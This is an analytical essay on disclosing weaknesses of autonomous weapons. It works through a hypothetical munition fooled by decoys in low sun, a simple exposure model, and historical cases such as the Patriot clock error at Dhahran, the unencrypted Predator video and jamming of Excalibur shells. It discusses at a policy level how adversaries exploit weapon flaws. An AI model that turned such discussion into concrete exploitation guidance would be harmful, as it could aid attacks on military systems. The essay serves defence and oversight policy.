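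Defenders can sometimes make what attackers have learned useless by changing their defenses. For example, an attacker's map of hidden pits goes out of date if the defender digs new ones every night. Swire suggested that software makers might ship many slightly different versions of a program for the same reason. Using several image-recognition models in the Lapwing would apply the same idea, but attacks that fool one model can also fool others, which would limit the benefit.

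### Who gains most from publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) applied the term "offense-defense balance", which international relations scholars use for the relative ease of attack and defence, to a piece of knowledge. They asked whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, through their own research or from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. The people who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

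Suppose the army publishes the conditions under which the Lapwing fails. A large state with captured munitions and a good laboratory would probably have found the fault anyway, so it gains some months. A militia that can build plywood decoys but has no laboratory gains far more. If the army also publishes instructions for building the decoy, groups with hardly any technical skill benefit too. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a disclosure only by its effect on the most capable enemy, who is the least affected.

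Shevlane and Dafoe ask equally important questions about defenders: whether they would have known about the weakness already, how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Publishing flaws in ordinary software tends to help defenders, since programmers can often write a complete patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a discovery about door locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. No cheap countermeasure was fully effective, and building owners all over the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

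The Lapwing's light fault is more like the lock example than the software example. The army's own testers found it, so the owner would learn nothing from publication. Outside scientists might offer ideas, but they don't have the munition's code or its pictures. The repair is also slow and may only partly fix the fault.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that someone else soon will. If everyone in a field reasons this way, everyone publishes. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their claims cover only security and leave out benefits of openness such as civilian control, which may outweigh a loss of security.

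### The argument over obscurity in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating program, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used arguments from that field. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a program built to write fake news, published it, arguing that malicious people could easily make their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that obscurity does not provide security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

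Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both camps had relied too much on the comparison with software. In one case they cited, criminals telephoned a company using an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

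Hall and colleagues are more favourable to openness. They point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone describes it, that a malicious person may find it too, and that other designers can learn from a published attack. Many security specialists believe that with enough people looking, someone will easily spot any bug, but this works only if people actually look and the developers fix what those people find. Hall and colleagues describe a graded process in which the developers hear about a flaw before the public does, rather than recommending that everyone be told at once. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether flaws should normally be made public eventually.

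Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts apply more strongly to weapons, because repairs are slow and few outsiders can help with them. A proposal by Hall and colleagues shows how hard it is to apply computer security practices to weapons. They want AI developers to describe precisely when a system is not guaranteed to work. Such a document would be extremely useful to a lawyer reviewing the Lapwing, but an enemy would probably want it more than the source code.

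### An illustration with assumed rates

A simple model can illustrate how these considerations interact. Its rates are assumed and stay constant over time, and its numbers do not describe any real weapon.

An enemy who has not been told about a flaw finds it at rate *a* per year, so the average wait is 1/*a* years. The owner repairs it at rate *s* if it stays secret and at rate *f* if someone publishes it. The aim is to keep exposure low, where exposure is the expected number of years the enemy knows about the flaw before the owner repairs it.

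Under secrecy, the enemy finds the flaw before the owner repairs it with probability a/(a + s). If that happens, the repair still takes another 1/s years on average, because with a constant rate the time that has already passed makes no difference. Multiplying the two gives:

exposure under secrecy = a/(s(a + s))

Under publication the enemy knows from the first day, so the exposure is the whole average repair time:

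exposure under publication = 1/f

Suppose a secret repair takes five years on average (s = 0.2). If the enemy needs about 17 years on average to find the weakness (a = 0.06), secrecy gives an exposure of 1.15 years, so publication does better only if it brings the average repair time below about 14 months. If the enemy needs two years on average (a = 0.5), secrecy gives an exposure of 3.57 years, and publication does better if it brings the average repair time below that.

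The owner can also tell only the people able to make the repair, who then complete it at rate g. The exposure is then a/(g(a + g)), which is the secrecy formula with g in place of s. With a at 0.06 and g at 1, it is about 21 days. The table compares the three policies when a repair takes five years under secrecy and one year under either kind of disclosure.

| Enemy's yearly rate of discovery (a) | Secrecy (s = 0.2) | Telling only the repairers (g = 1) | Publication (f = 1) |
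|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.15 years | 21 days | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 3.57 years | 4 months | 1 year |
| 5 | 4.81 years | 10 months | 1 year |

If the repairers work equally fast either way, telling them privately always gives less exposure than publication, because the enemy may not find the flaw before it is fixed. Publication can therefore reduce exposure only if it speeds up repairs, as it might if a ministry ignored its testers until a newspaper embarrassed it. Leaks reduce the advantage of telling the repairers privately but do not eliminate it. If leaks raised the enemy's discovery rate from 0.06 to 0.16, exposure would rise from 21 days to about 50.

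The model leaves out accidents that no enemy causes. Farmers face five years of danger from the light fault under secrecy and one year under either alternative, whether or not the enemy has noticed it. A reviewer who cares mainly about the farmers should compare repair times and can ignore *a*.

The model also doesn't cover flaws that nobody can repair. Publishing such a flaw gives the enemy a permanent advantage, while secrecy delays that advantage by 1/a years. The delay is two years at the middle rate in the table and about 17 years at the lowest, by which time the weapon might no longer be in use.

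Limits on use are also missing. Within a day, the army could forbid launches when the sun is low, and it would need to tell only the operators and their commanders. This would protect the farmers long before any repair, although an enemy that noticed the pattern could move its vehicles at dusk.

### How quickly others find a flaw

The lowest rate in the table is similar to one that researchers have measured for software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* summarises a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND. They examined a private collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws still unknown to the public. The chance that someone else would independently find a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and under 1% within 90 days. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. These figures support keeping flaws secret, but the collection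 was small and may have been unusual.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap in *Taking Stock*. More than one party had discovered 12.7% of the flaws in their data. The figure was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that the data covered more than 4,300 flaws. It also gives a higher estimate from an earlier version of *Taking Stock*, 15% to 20% within a year, which the October 2017 revision replaced.

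Neither study fits the model's assumption of a constant rate. At RAND's one-year rate, about 1.4% of flaws should have been rediscovered within 90 days, but the study found fewer. For Chrome and Android, rediscoveries were concentrated early, with over 60% coming in the first month after the original disclosure. Both studies also covered widely used software, and neither measured how long a military laboratory would need to find a flaw in a particular captured weapon. Such a laboratory would have more motive than a typical bug hunter, but might have only one damaged specimen.

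*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread faster and to more targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. Earlier attacks may be tolerable for a company with a patch nearly ready. They would be much worse for the army that owns the Lapwing, because they would come before it had retrained anything.

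The discovery rates are out of date because AI systems now do much more of the searching than they did in 2017. A state can run many of these systems at once, so an enemy with a copy of a weapon's code is likely to find its flaws sooner. AI can also help an enemy infer a flaw by combining public facts. But faster discovery does not by itself favour one policy over another. If AI made everything in the model twice as fast, including repairs, every exposure would last half as long and the policies would rank in the same order.

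For the Lapwing, AI will probably speed up discovery more than repair. It can help write a patch within minutes, but retraining still needs new photographs and flight tests. This is like moving down a row in the table. Secrecy becomes a worse choice, private notice loses some of its advantage, and publication is no better or worse than before. AI may also change who is in the Goldilocks zone. Weak groups could enter it by using AI to apply a published flaw they would not have understood, while stronger ones could leave it by using AI to find the flaw without any publication.

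### Does secrecy slow repairs?

Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth professor, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that in a long peacetime rivalry, openness strengthens a democracy more than it strengthens the country's adversaries. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions.

Kantrowitz's explanation was that powerful people protect some errors, which he called cherished errors, for the sake of prestige, politics or money. Scientists working in the open can attack such an error in journals and meetings. In a secret project the outcome depends on who has more political strength, even if the two sides argue in technical language. If a programmer mislabelled some of the Lapwing's training pictures, a colleague can correct them without upsetting anyone, but the light fault may never be repaired if admitting it would cancel the contract on which a general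 has staked his career. In the model's terms, Kantrowitz thought that s is low for exactly the flaws that matter most.

Kantrowitz thought some secrecy was justified, such as hiding the positions of submarines. He also discussed a case close to the Lapwing's. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, would have had to tell real warheads from decoys. Kantrowitz wanted the designs of decoys "carefully guarded", because an adversary who knew a design could more easily recognise the decoy. But he wanted open academic research, separate from the secret programme, on the science of telling decoys from warheads, so that the public could judge whether the plan was feasible. Similarly, a university could study how low sun affects vehicle recognition in general without handling a Lapwing.

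Kantrowitz's evidence for his broader claim is thin. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, had complained that open research on cryptography would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred from this that those countries' secret agencies must be missing things that a handful of mathematicians could find, and that the NSA might be too. The inference is clever, but it is about one field. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic review, observes that he offered few examples and fewer sources, and that private companies often develop products in secret without failing in the way he predicted.

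Kantrowitz also believed that secrecy works for a short time, especially in new wartime organisations, and then corrupts the institutions that practise it. A commenter on the review doubted this because the NSA and DARPA have done secret work for decades without obviously getting worse, and the NSA probably discovered an important codebreaking method years before academics did. The commenter preferred disclosing information in whatever way gives good actors the largest advantage over bad ones, which sometimes means telling only the good ones.

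The case for disclosing the Lapwing's fault holds if officials with something to lose act more slowly when nobody outside the programme is watching, even without the claim about gradual decay. That seems likely, but the watchers need not be the public. A committee that can withhold money may frighten the general as much as a newspaper would.

### Capabilities that lose their value once known

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes military capabilities that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed the secret, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

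A capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. To decide whether to reveal one, Green and Long suggest asking whether it is unique and how easily the other side could counter it. They cite Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command. It exploited flaws that the Soviets could probably have fixed fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to hide it. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures. Green and Long (2019) similarly conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability when they may be able to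 duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

An enemy who has discovered the Lapwing's light fault holds a secret like Canopy Wing. It is valuable in a war, but the army could ruin it by retraining the software or changing the hours of launch. A careful enemy would therefore save its decoys for a war rather than put them out in a border skirmish. This makes the rate *a* very hard to observe, since the army cannot take an absence of decoys as a sign that nobody has found the fault. Counts of rediscovered software flaws have the same gap, because they miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet.

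Armies also have reasons to advertise their weapons. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's later article, adds that a state can do both by showing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical data. For the Lapwing, this would mean publicising a successful strike on a tank while saying nothing about tractors. The display might deter an enemy, but it would also lead legislators to overrate the weapon they are paying for.

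Secrecy can leave an army's own people ignorant too. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. These programmes then appear in the game as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", and the players have to trust that they will work. Holmes adds that a weapon is likely to disappoint in battle if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. If the army had hidden the Lapwing so well that few crews trained with it in winter, it might not have found out about the tractors before a war.

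## What has happened when weapon weaknesses were kept secret or became known?

Past weapons provide only a rough test of the arguments about secrecy, because few of them were autonomous. A depth charge explodes at a preset depth, a pilot flies the Predator drone by remote control, and the Excalibur shell steers to coordinates that a person has chosen. The Patriot air defence system came closer to autonomy, since its crew could let it select and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Some recent drones in Ukraine can also find their own targets.

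### Congressman May and the depth charges, 1943

In June 1943, Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, held a press conference after touring American bases in the Pacific. Families were frightened for their sons in the submarine service, and May told reporters that the crews were surviving at high rates because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too near the surface. According to *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* (2026), naval officers had told him this in classified briefings. Press agencies sent the story out the same day, and newspapers printed it, including one in Honolulu, where the Pacific submarine fleet was based.

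Early in the war, Japan's standard depth charge could explode at about 100 or 200 feet, while the newest American submarines could dive to 400, so their captains went below the charges and waited. After the press conference, Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, wrote to a colleague that Congressman May "would be pleased to know that the Japs set them deeper now". He estimated the new depth at around 250 feet. After the war, he said that the indiscretion had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men.

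The military still uses the story to teach people to keep secrets, but the evidence for Lockwood's figure is weak. The U.S. Navy Bureau of Ships' *Submarine Report* (1949), then confidential, records that Japan adopted a new depth charge in 1942, before May spoke. Crews could set it to any of five depths between 98 and 480 feet. The Japanese probably used both types in 1943 until the old ones ran out, so their explosions would have become deeper that year even if May had not spoken. Neither type could be set to 250 feet, Lockwood's estimate. The nearest setting was 292 feet, but the fuses were inaccurate enough that some charges could still have gone off near 250.

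The Japanese also never worked out how deep their targets were. In *Convoy HI-72*, the historian Michael Sturma describes an attack on a Japanese convoy in September 1944, fifteen months after the press conference. The submarine Sealion survived 31 depth charges unharmed, at times at depths of more than 500 feet. Sturma writes that Japanese forces still tended to set their charges too shallow.

The loss figures also cast doubt on Lockwood's claim. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war. By the Bureau of Ships' estimates, depth charges or aircraft bombs certainly, probably or possibly sank 25 of them, and six more disappeared for unknown reasons. Lockwood's ten would be two fifths of those 25, some of which sank before May spoke. Losses could also have risen because more submarines were at sea. According to Sturma, the number patrolling the Pacific grew from 47 to 104 in the fifteen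 months from February 1943.

People most often connect May with the loss of the submarine Wahoo, which sank with all 80 men in October 1943. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that a bomb hit it near the conning tower. The wreck lies in 213 feet of water, too shallow for any submarine to have escaped by diving to 400 feet. May's remark may have encouraged the Japanese to use deep settings they already had, but nobody has shown that it led to the loss of any submarine.

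The case also differs from the Lapwing's because the faulty weapon was Japanese, so May was telling its owner about a fault that the owner's enemy was exploiting. The equivalent would be an enemy politician saying on television that his country's decoys fool the Lapwing at dusk, which would help the army that owns the Lapwing. A Japanese crew could also fix the fault by choosing another setting, far faster than the Lapwing's owner could retrain its software.

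Lockwood meanwhile fought a long campaign to get the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance to fix American torpedoes, which ran too deep or failed to explode. Keeping these faults secret from the Japanese did not protect the crews from them, and two American submarines sank when their own torpedoes malfunctioned.

May kept his chairmanship and faced no official consequences for the press conference. After the war, a Senate committee found that he had taken payments while steering munitions contracts to two businessmen. Their mortar shells had defective fuses that killed an estimated 38 American soldiers. A jury convicted May of bribery in 1947. Any plan to tell closed committees about a weapon's faults has to account for members who might reveal them or have a reason to protect the supplier.

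### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people. A Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. By May the press was reporting that Army investigators blamed a computer failure (Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*). The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), from what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

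When the Patriot's radar detected something that might be a Scud, its computer predicted where the object would be a moment later. It then searched only the range gate, a small region of sky around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and tracked it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer ignored the missile.

To make the prediction, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The stored value was therefore too small by about 0.000000095 of a second. The clock ticks 36,000 times an hour, so after *h* hours:

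clock error = 36,000 × *h* × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 × *h* seconds

shift of the range gate = speed of the target × clock error

A missile that travels about two kilometres a second covers about two-thirds of a kilometre in a third of a second. The first three columns of the table come from GAO. Israeli measurements showed a shift of 20% of the gate after eight hours, and the last column extrapolates from that figure in proportion to time.

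| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At 50% the missile is on the edge of the gate, and the system loses it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. (GAO's distances imply a target moving at 2,000 metres a second, a little faster than the 3,750 miles an hour that it gives for a Scud. At that lower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

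People in the programme had known about the error for two weeks. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the systems down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data on 11 February. Its engineers confirmed the fault and released corrected software on 16 February. Nobody used the Israeli data to do the simple calculation of how long a Patriot could run before it stopped working.

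On 21 February the office sent a message telling users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that better software was on its way, but it did not specify how long that meant. Officials told GAO that they saw no need for more detail because they had presumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Delivery took ten days because the Army had to arrange transport during the war.

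The crew did not need the new software. Switching the system off and on again reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day.

Officials left the number out because they misjudged how soldiers were using the weapon, and GAO's account does not suggest that they were trying to hide it from Iraq. A precise warning would have been almost no use to Iraq anyway. To exploit the fault, its missile crews would have needed to know how long a particular battery had been running, and operators who had the number could have prevented the fault by restarting their battery every few hours.

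The Patriot could engage targets automatically, so this case is more relevant to autonomous weapons than the others. Engineers had designed the system to move around Europe, run for only a few hours in each place, and shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound. In the Gulf it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. It failed because conditions had changed, much as the Lapwing fails in winter. An instruction in the Lapwing's manual to avoid "very low" sun would repeat the mistake of 21 February, because operators wouldn't know how low was too low.

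Private disclosure partly worked. An ally gave its data to the people who could make the repair, and they finished the code within five days. But the soldiers at Dhahran did not get the information in a form they could use.

### The Predator's open video, 1990s to 2014

In December 2008, American troops in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained video from American drones. They found more on other laptops the following July. The Wall Street Journal first reported the interceptions in December 2009, and HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says* summarizes them. The Predator sent its video without encryption, and fighters recorded it with ordinary software such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95. Officials said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the aircraft or taken control of them.

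The Pentagon had known about the open link since its operations over Bosnia in the 1990s, according to Journal reporting quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009). IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* explains that encryption would have delayed the drone and raised its price, and that officials assumed local enemies would not know how to exploit the lack of encryption. Some officials also worried that encryption would make it harder to share urgent pictures within the military and with allies, according to another Journal passage quoted by Willison (2009).

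In November 2001 John Locker, a British engineer who tracked commercial satellites as a hobby, noticed that a satellite used for television was also carrying live pictures from American spy planes and drones over the Balkans. Anyone in Europe with a normal satellite receiver could watch, and the transmissions included the coordinates of whatever the camera was pointed at. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Pentagon guidelines classified live drone imagery as Secret. Locker telephoned and wrote to American commands dozens of times to warn them. One officer replied that the problem was a "known hardware limitation" and that the chain of command was aware of it.

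Locker described the broadcasts in a satellite television magazine in May 2002, after about six months of private warnings, and news organisations reported the story in June. *Spy plane channel* (2002), a post on the linux-dvb mailing list, reproduces the opening of a CNN report that American officials planned to encrypt the data. Iraqi militants later tapped a different transmission route, but it had the same weakness, and anyone responsible for the Predator could have made the connection.

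In 2004 and 2005, officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff discussed the danger that Russia or China might intercept a drone's video, doctor it and feed the false version to American commanders. One officer feared that a commander would see an empty landscape while a tank brigade approached. Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004* reports that more senior officers largely dismissed the concern because roadside bombs were killing soldiers at the time. That priority was reasonable, but it left the video link open to interception.

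The repair went slowly even after the scandal. HeraldNet reported that encrypting the whole fleet meant changing at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations. In 2012 Stars and Stripes, citing Wired magazine, reported that more than half of the Predators and Reapers were still broadcasting without encryption, although an official had told Reuters in December 2009 that the problem was "an old issue that was addressed and fixed". Wired's source did not expect the work to be complete until 2014.

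In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier put much of the blame for the unprotected video on the military's own security rules. He argued that the rules for managing keys and handling classified equipment suited the Cold War but were too burdensome for video that many ordinary soldiers had to watch. He wanted a lighter and less secure kind of encryption.

It is unclear how much the militants gained. Big Think relays an anonymous Air Force officer's remark that one militia in Baghdad "sometimes" seemed to have better early warning of raids. This is only one officer's impression, but it is plausible, because people who can watch a drone's video feed can tell when it is filming their house.

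In this case secrecy protected very little. A hobbyist in England found the same kind of weakness with a satellite dish, and militants in Iraq found it with a cheap program. Publication did not bring a quick repair either. The weakness was made public in 2002 and again in 2009, but in 2012 the fleet was still only partly encrypted. In the exposure model, publication helps only if it makes the owner repair the flaw faster, and here it seems to have done so only modestly. Defence officials said that they had started technical changes when they discovered the intercepts, before the newspapers knew. They apparently responded more to evidence that an enemy was already using the flaw than to earlier warnings that an enemy could use it.

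Unlike the Predator, an autonomous weapon might send no video at all, which would remove this weakness. But the Joint Staff's fear of doctored pictures becomes more serious without a pilot. A soldier who can see the tanks may radio a commander who has a false picture on his screen, but if the picture goes straight into targeting software, the weapon may act on it before anyone objects.

### GAO's report without names, 2018

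In 2018, GAO published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how well the Pentagon was protecting its weapons against hackers. To keep the report unclassified, so that anyone could read it, GAO described the kinds of problem it found but did not name the weapons whose tests it had reviewed or give the details of their flaws.

Testers found serious flaws in nearly every weapon under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. According to OODA Loop (2018), a two-person team got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and another made messages appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often did not notice intrusions, and on one system warnings were so common that operators had stopped paying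 attention to them.

Some results were better. Sean Lygaas reports that in one test a weapon satisfactorily kept out remote intruders, though not people who already had inside access. He also quotes GAO's judgement that the flaws known to the Pentagon were probably "a fraction" of the total, because the tests were limited. Test teams have days or weeks to look for flaws that an enemy state may have years to find.

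The repair failures GAO found are more troubling than the break-ins. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the old flaws again to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution, but that a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented. The Intercept (2018) reports that another programme was supposed to install patches within three weeks but needed months because it had to test each one first. Weapons deployed around the world took longer still. GAO concluded that some were operating with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

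Secrecy contributed to this. Programme officials told GAO that if an enemy attacked their weapon through its software, classification might prevent the intelligence agencies from giving them the details. The people who had to fix the weapon would then know there had been an attack but not what it had done. If two weapons used the same radio, the engineers working on one might not learn of an attack on the other, and an enemy who had broken into both would know more about their common flaw than either team.

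The report's level of detail seems well chosen. Senators learned from it that the problem affected almost the whole arsenal and that programmes were leaving old flaws in place. An enemy could learn that American weapons had weak passwords and slow patches, but any competent intelligence service would have tried exploiting those anyway. Because the report withheld names, outsiders could not check later whether a particular weapon had improved, or which contractor had made the error, though a committee can get the names in a closed session.

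The findings apply to autonomous weapons almost unchanged, but they cover only ordinary software, so a weapon could pass every test in the report and still attack civilian vehicles such as tractors.

When GAO returned to the subject in March 2021, it found that the Pentagon was testing more, and earlier in development, but that three of the five programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Such contracts do not oblige suppliers to build the protection that testers will later look for.

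GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver new technology quickly and within budget, which suggests that it is now under pressure to move faster. Meanwhile, the office that checks the Pentagon's operational testing has been shrinking. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office had between 237 and 266 programmes on its oversight list in the fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and that the number then fell sharply within a year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, and others because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight.

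Staff who remained told GAO that they each had more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. GAO warned that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls", though it had not confirmed a case. Nobody can tell operators or a committee about a flaw that no tester has found, a problem that arguments about disclosure usually ignore. The withdrawal of US test reports in 2026 has also made it harder for people outside the Pentagon to notice what is missing.

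### Jamming and capture in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly an enemy can learn about a weapon without reading about it. The best-known example is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses satellite navigation to steer towards coordinates the gun crew chooses. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that about 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, he said, Russian jamming had reduced the hit rate to 6%.

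That May, the Washington Post reported, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that the shell's success rate had dropped below 10% and that Ukraine had stopped using it in 2023. The figures in both accounts are hard to check. They agree on how far accuracy fell, but the Post described a decline over months, so Patt's six weeks may be too short or may describe one stretch of the front.

The numbers were published after Ukraine had given up on the shell, so Russia did not learn any of this from them. Russian crews already knew that jamming could work. They still had to find out how much power to use, on which frequencies, and where to put the jammers, but they could do that by trying different setups and watching where the shells landed. In Swire's terms, they had many attempts, learned from each one and could share what worked, so keeping the weakness secret could not have protected the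 shell for long. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine was most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared.

Drone makers on both sides responded to jamming by relying less on radio links and satellites. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. In most of these systems, a person still chose the target and software guided the drone on its final approach. If her figures are right, this limited autonomy offset most of the effect of jamming.

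Russia was working on the same problem. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published its findings from the wreckage of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below it with stored pictures, and its main computer uses a commercial Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board. Ukrainian engineers could learn this from the wreckage without a leaked document, and they could also infer some of the drone's likely weaknesses. For example, it may lose its way when snow or shelling makes the ground look different from the stored pictures.

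An army that captures a weapon can even copy it. RealClearInvestigations' *Newest Low-Cost Weapon* (2026) reports that the United States reverse-engineered Iranian long-range drones and was using the resulting drones against Iran by March 2026. Copying a weapon also lets a laboratory build as many working specimens as it wants to test.

These accounts give a fair idea of how fast armies adapt to jamming and how fast drone makers get around it, but a much poorer idea of how fast soldiers learn to fool image recognition, which is the concern with the Lapwing. The pace could be similar, because plywood and paint are cheaper than jammers. But it could also be slower, because a jammer's crew can see a drone veer off and change the settings within minutes, whereas a soldier whose decoy draws fire at dusk may not realise for a whole winter that the light mattered.

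The owner of an autonomous weapon should therefore put a time limit on keeping a flaw secret. Once the weapon is in daily use, the owner's troops need to learn the details at least as quickly as the enemy does.

### Secrets that held

All of these cases come from the public record, which overrepresents failures of secrecy because they produce wreckage, angry officials and newspaper stories. When secrecy works, the enemy doesn't react, the people involved say nothing and the files stay closed.

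The Pacific submarine war offers a far less famous example than May's press conference. From early 1943 the Allies could read Japan's merchant shipping code, and by late 1944 headquarters at Pearl Harbor could send the results to submarines on patrol within half an hour. Sturma studied reports by the crews of two Japanese ships in the September 1944 convoy on what they had learned from the attack. The crews rightly blamed American radar, but they overrated the submarines' radio telephones, which the submarine captains distrusted so much that they had met at sea and talked through megaphones. The reports did not mention codebreaking, because the Japanese did not know about it. Historians can describe this success only because governments eventually opened their files.

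A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose armies keep 100 weaknesses secret, and 80 of the secrets hold while 20 fail. If the public hears about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, it knows of ten failures and four successes. Secrecy then appears to fail 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Nobody knows the real proportions, so a government cannot use the known cases to estimate how likely its next secret is to hold.

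The record is also missing some of the harm that secrecy does. The clock error at Dhahran became public after it had let through a Scud that killed 28 people and a congressional subcommittee had asked for an investigation. If the Scud had landed in empty desert, the error might have remained an obscure line in a software update. If a Lapwing kills a farmer in a remote valley, the army may record a destroyed vehicle and never learn that it was a tractor. Harmful disclosures can go unnoticed too, because enemies don't announce that a published report has helped them.

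The cases are better evidence about how people use information once they have it, because auditors and historians could trace that step by step. At Dhahran the crew needed a number that the project office could have worked out from data it already had. The Predator's managers knew about the open link for over a decade, and GAO's testers broke into a weapon through flaws that its programme had already listed. The military could have done better in all three cases without telling the enemy anything. It needed to give its operators precise instructions and make its programmes repair the flaws they already knew about, and someone outside those programmes would have had to check that they did.

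## Can unclassified test reports add up to a guide for an enemy?

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a small Pentagon office, is the main check on new weapons from outside the programmes that build them. On 30 July 2026 it closed public access to 25 years of its annual reports, all unclassified. The Pentagon's stated reason, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

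The Pentagon was worried about aggregation, which means combining individually harmless facts into a sensitive picture. Even if officials were right to clear every line of each report for release, the reports together may still reveal too much. Critics therefore can't answer this concern just by pointing out that the reports were unclassified.

### What the testing office does

Congress created the office in 1983. Soldiers in Vietnam had died holding jammed M16 rifles, which the military had issued without fixing known problems. An anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had also failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, according to a letter the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published on 12 August.

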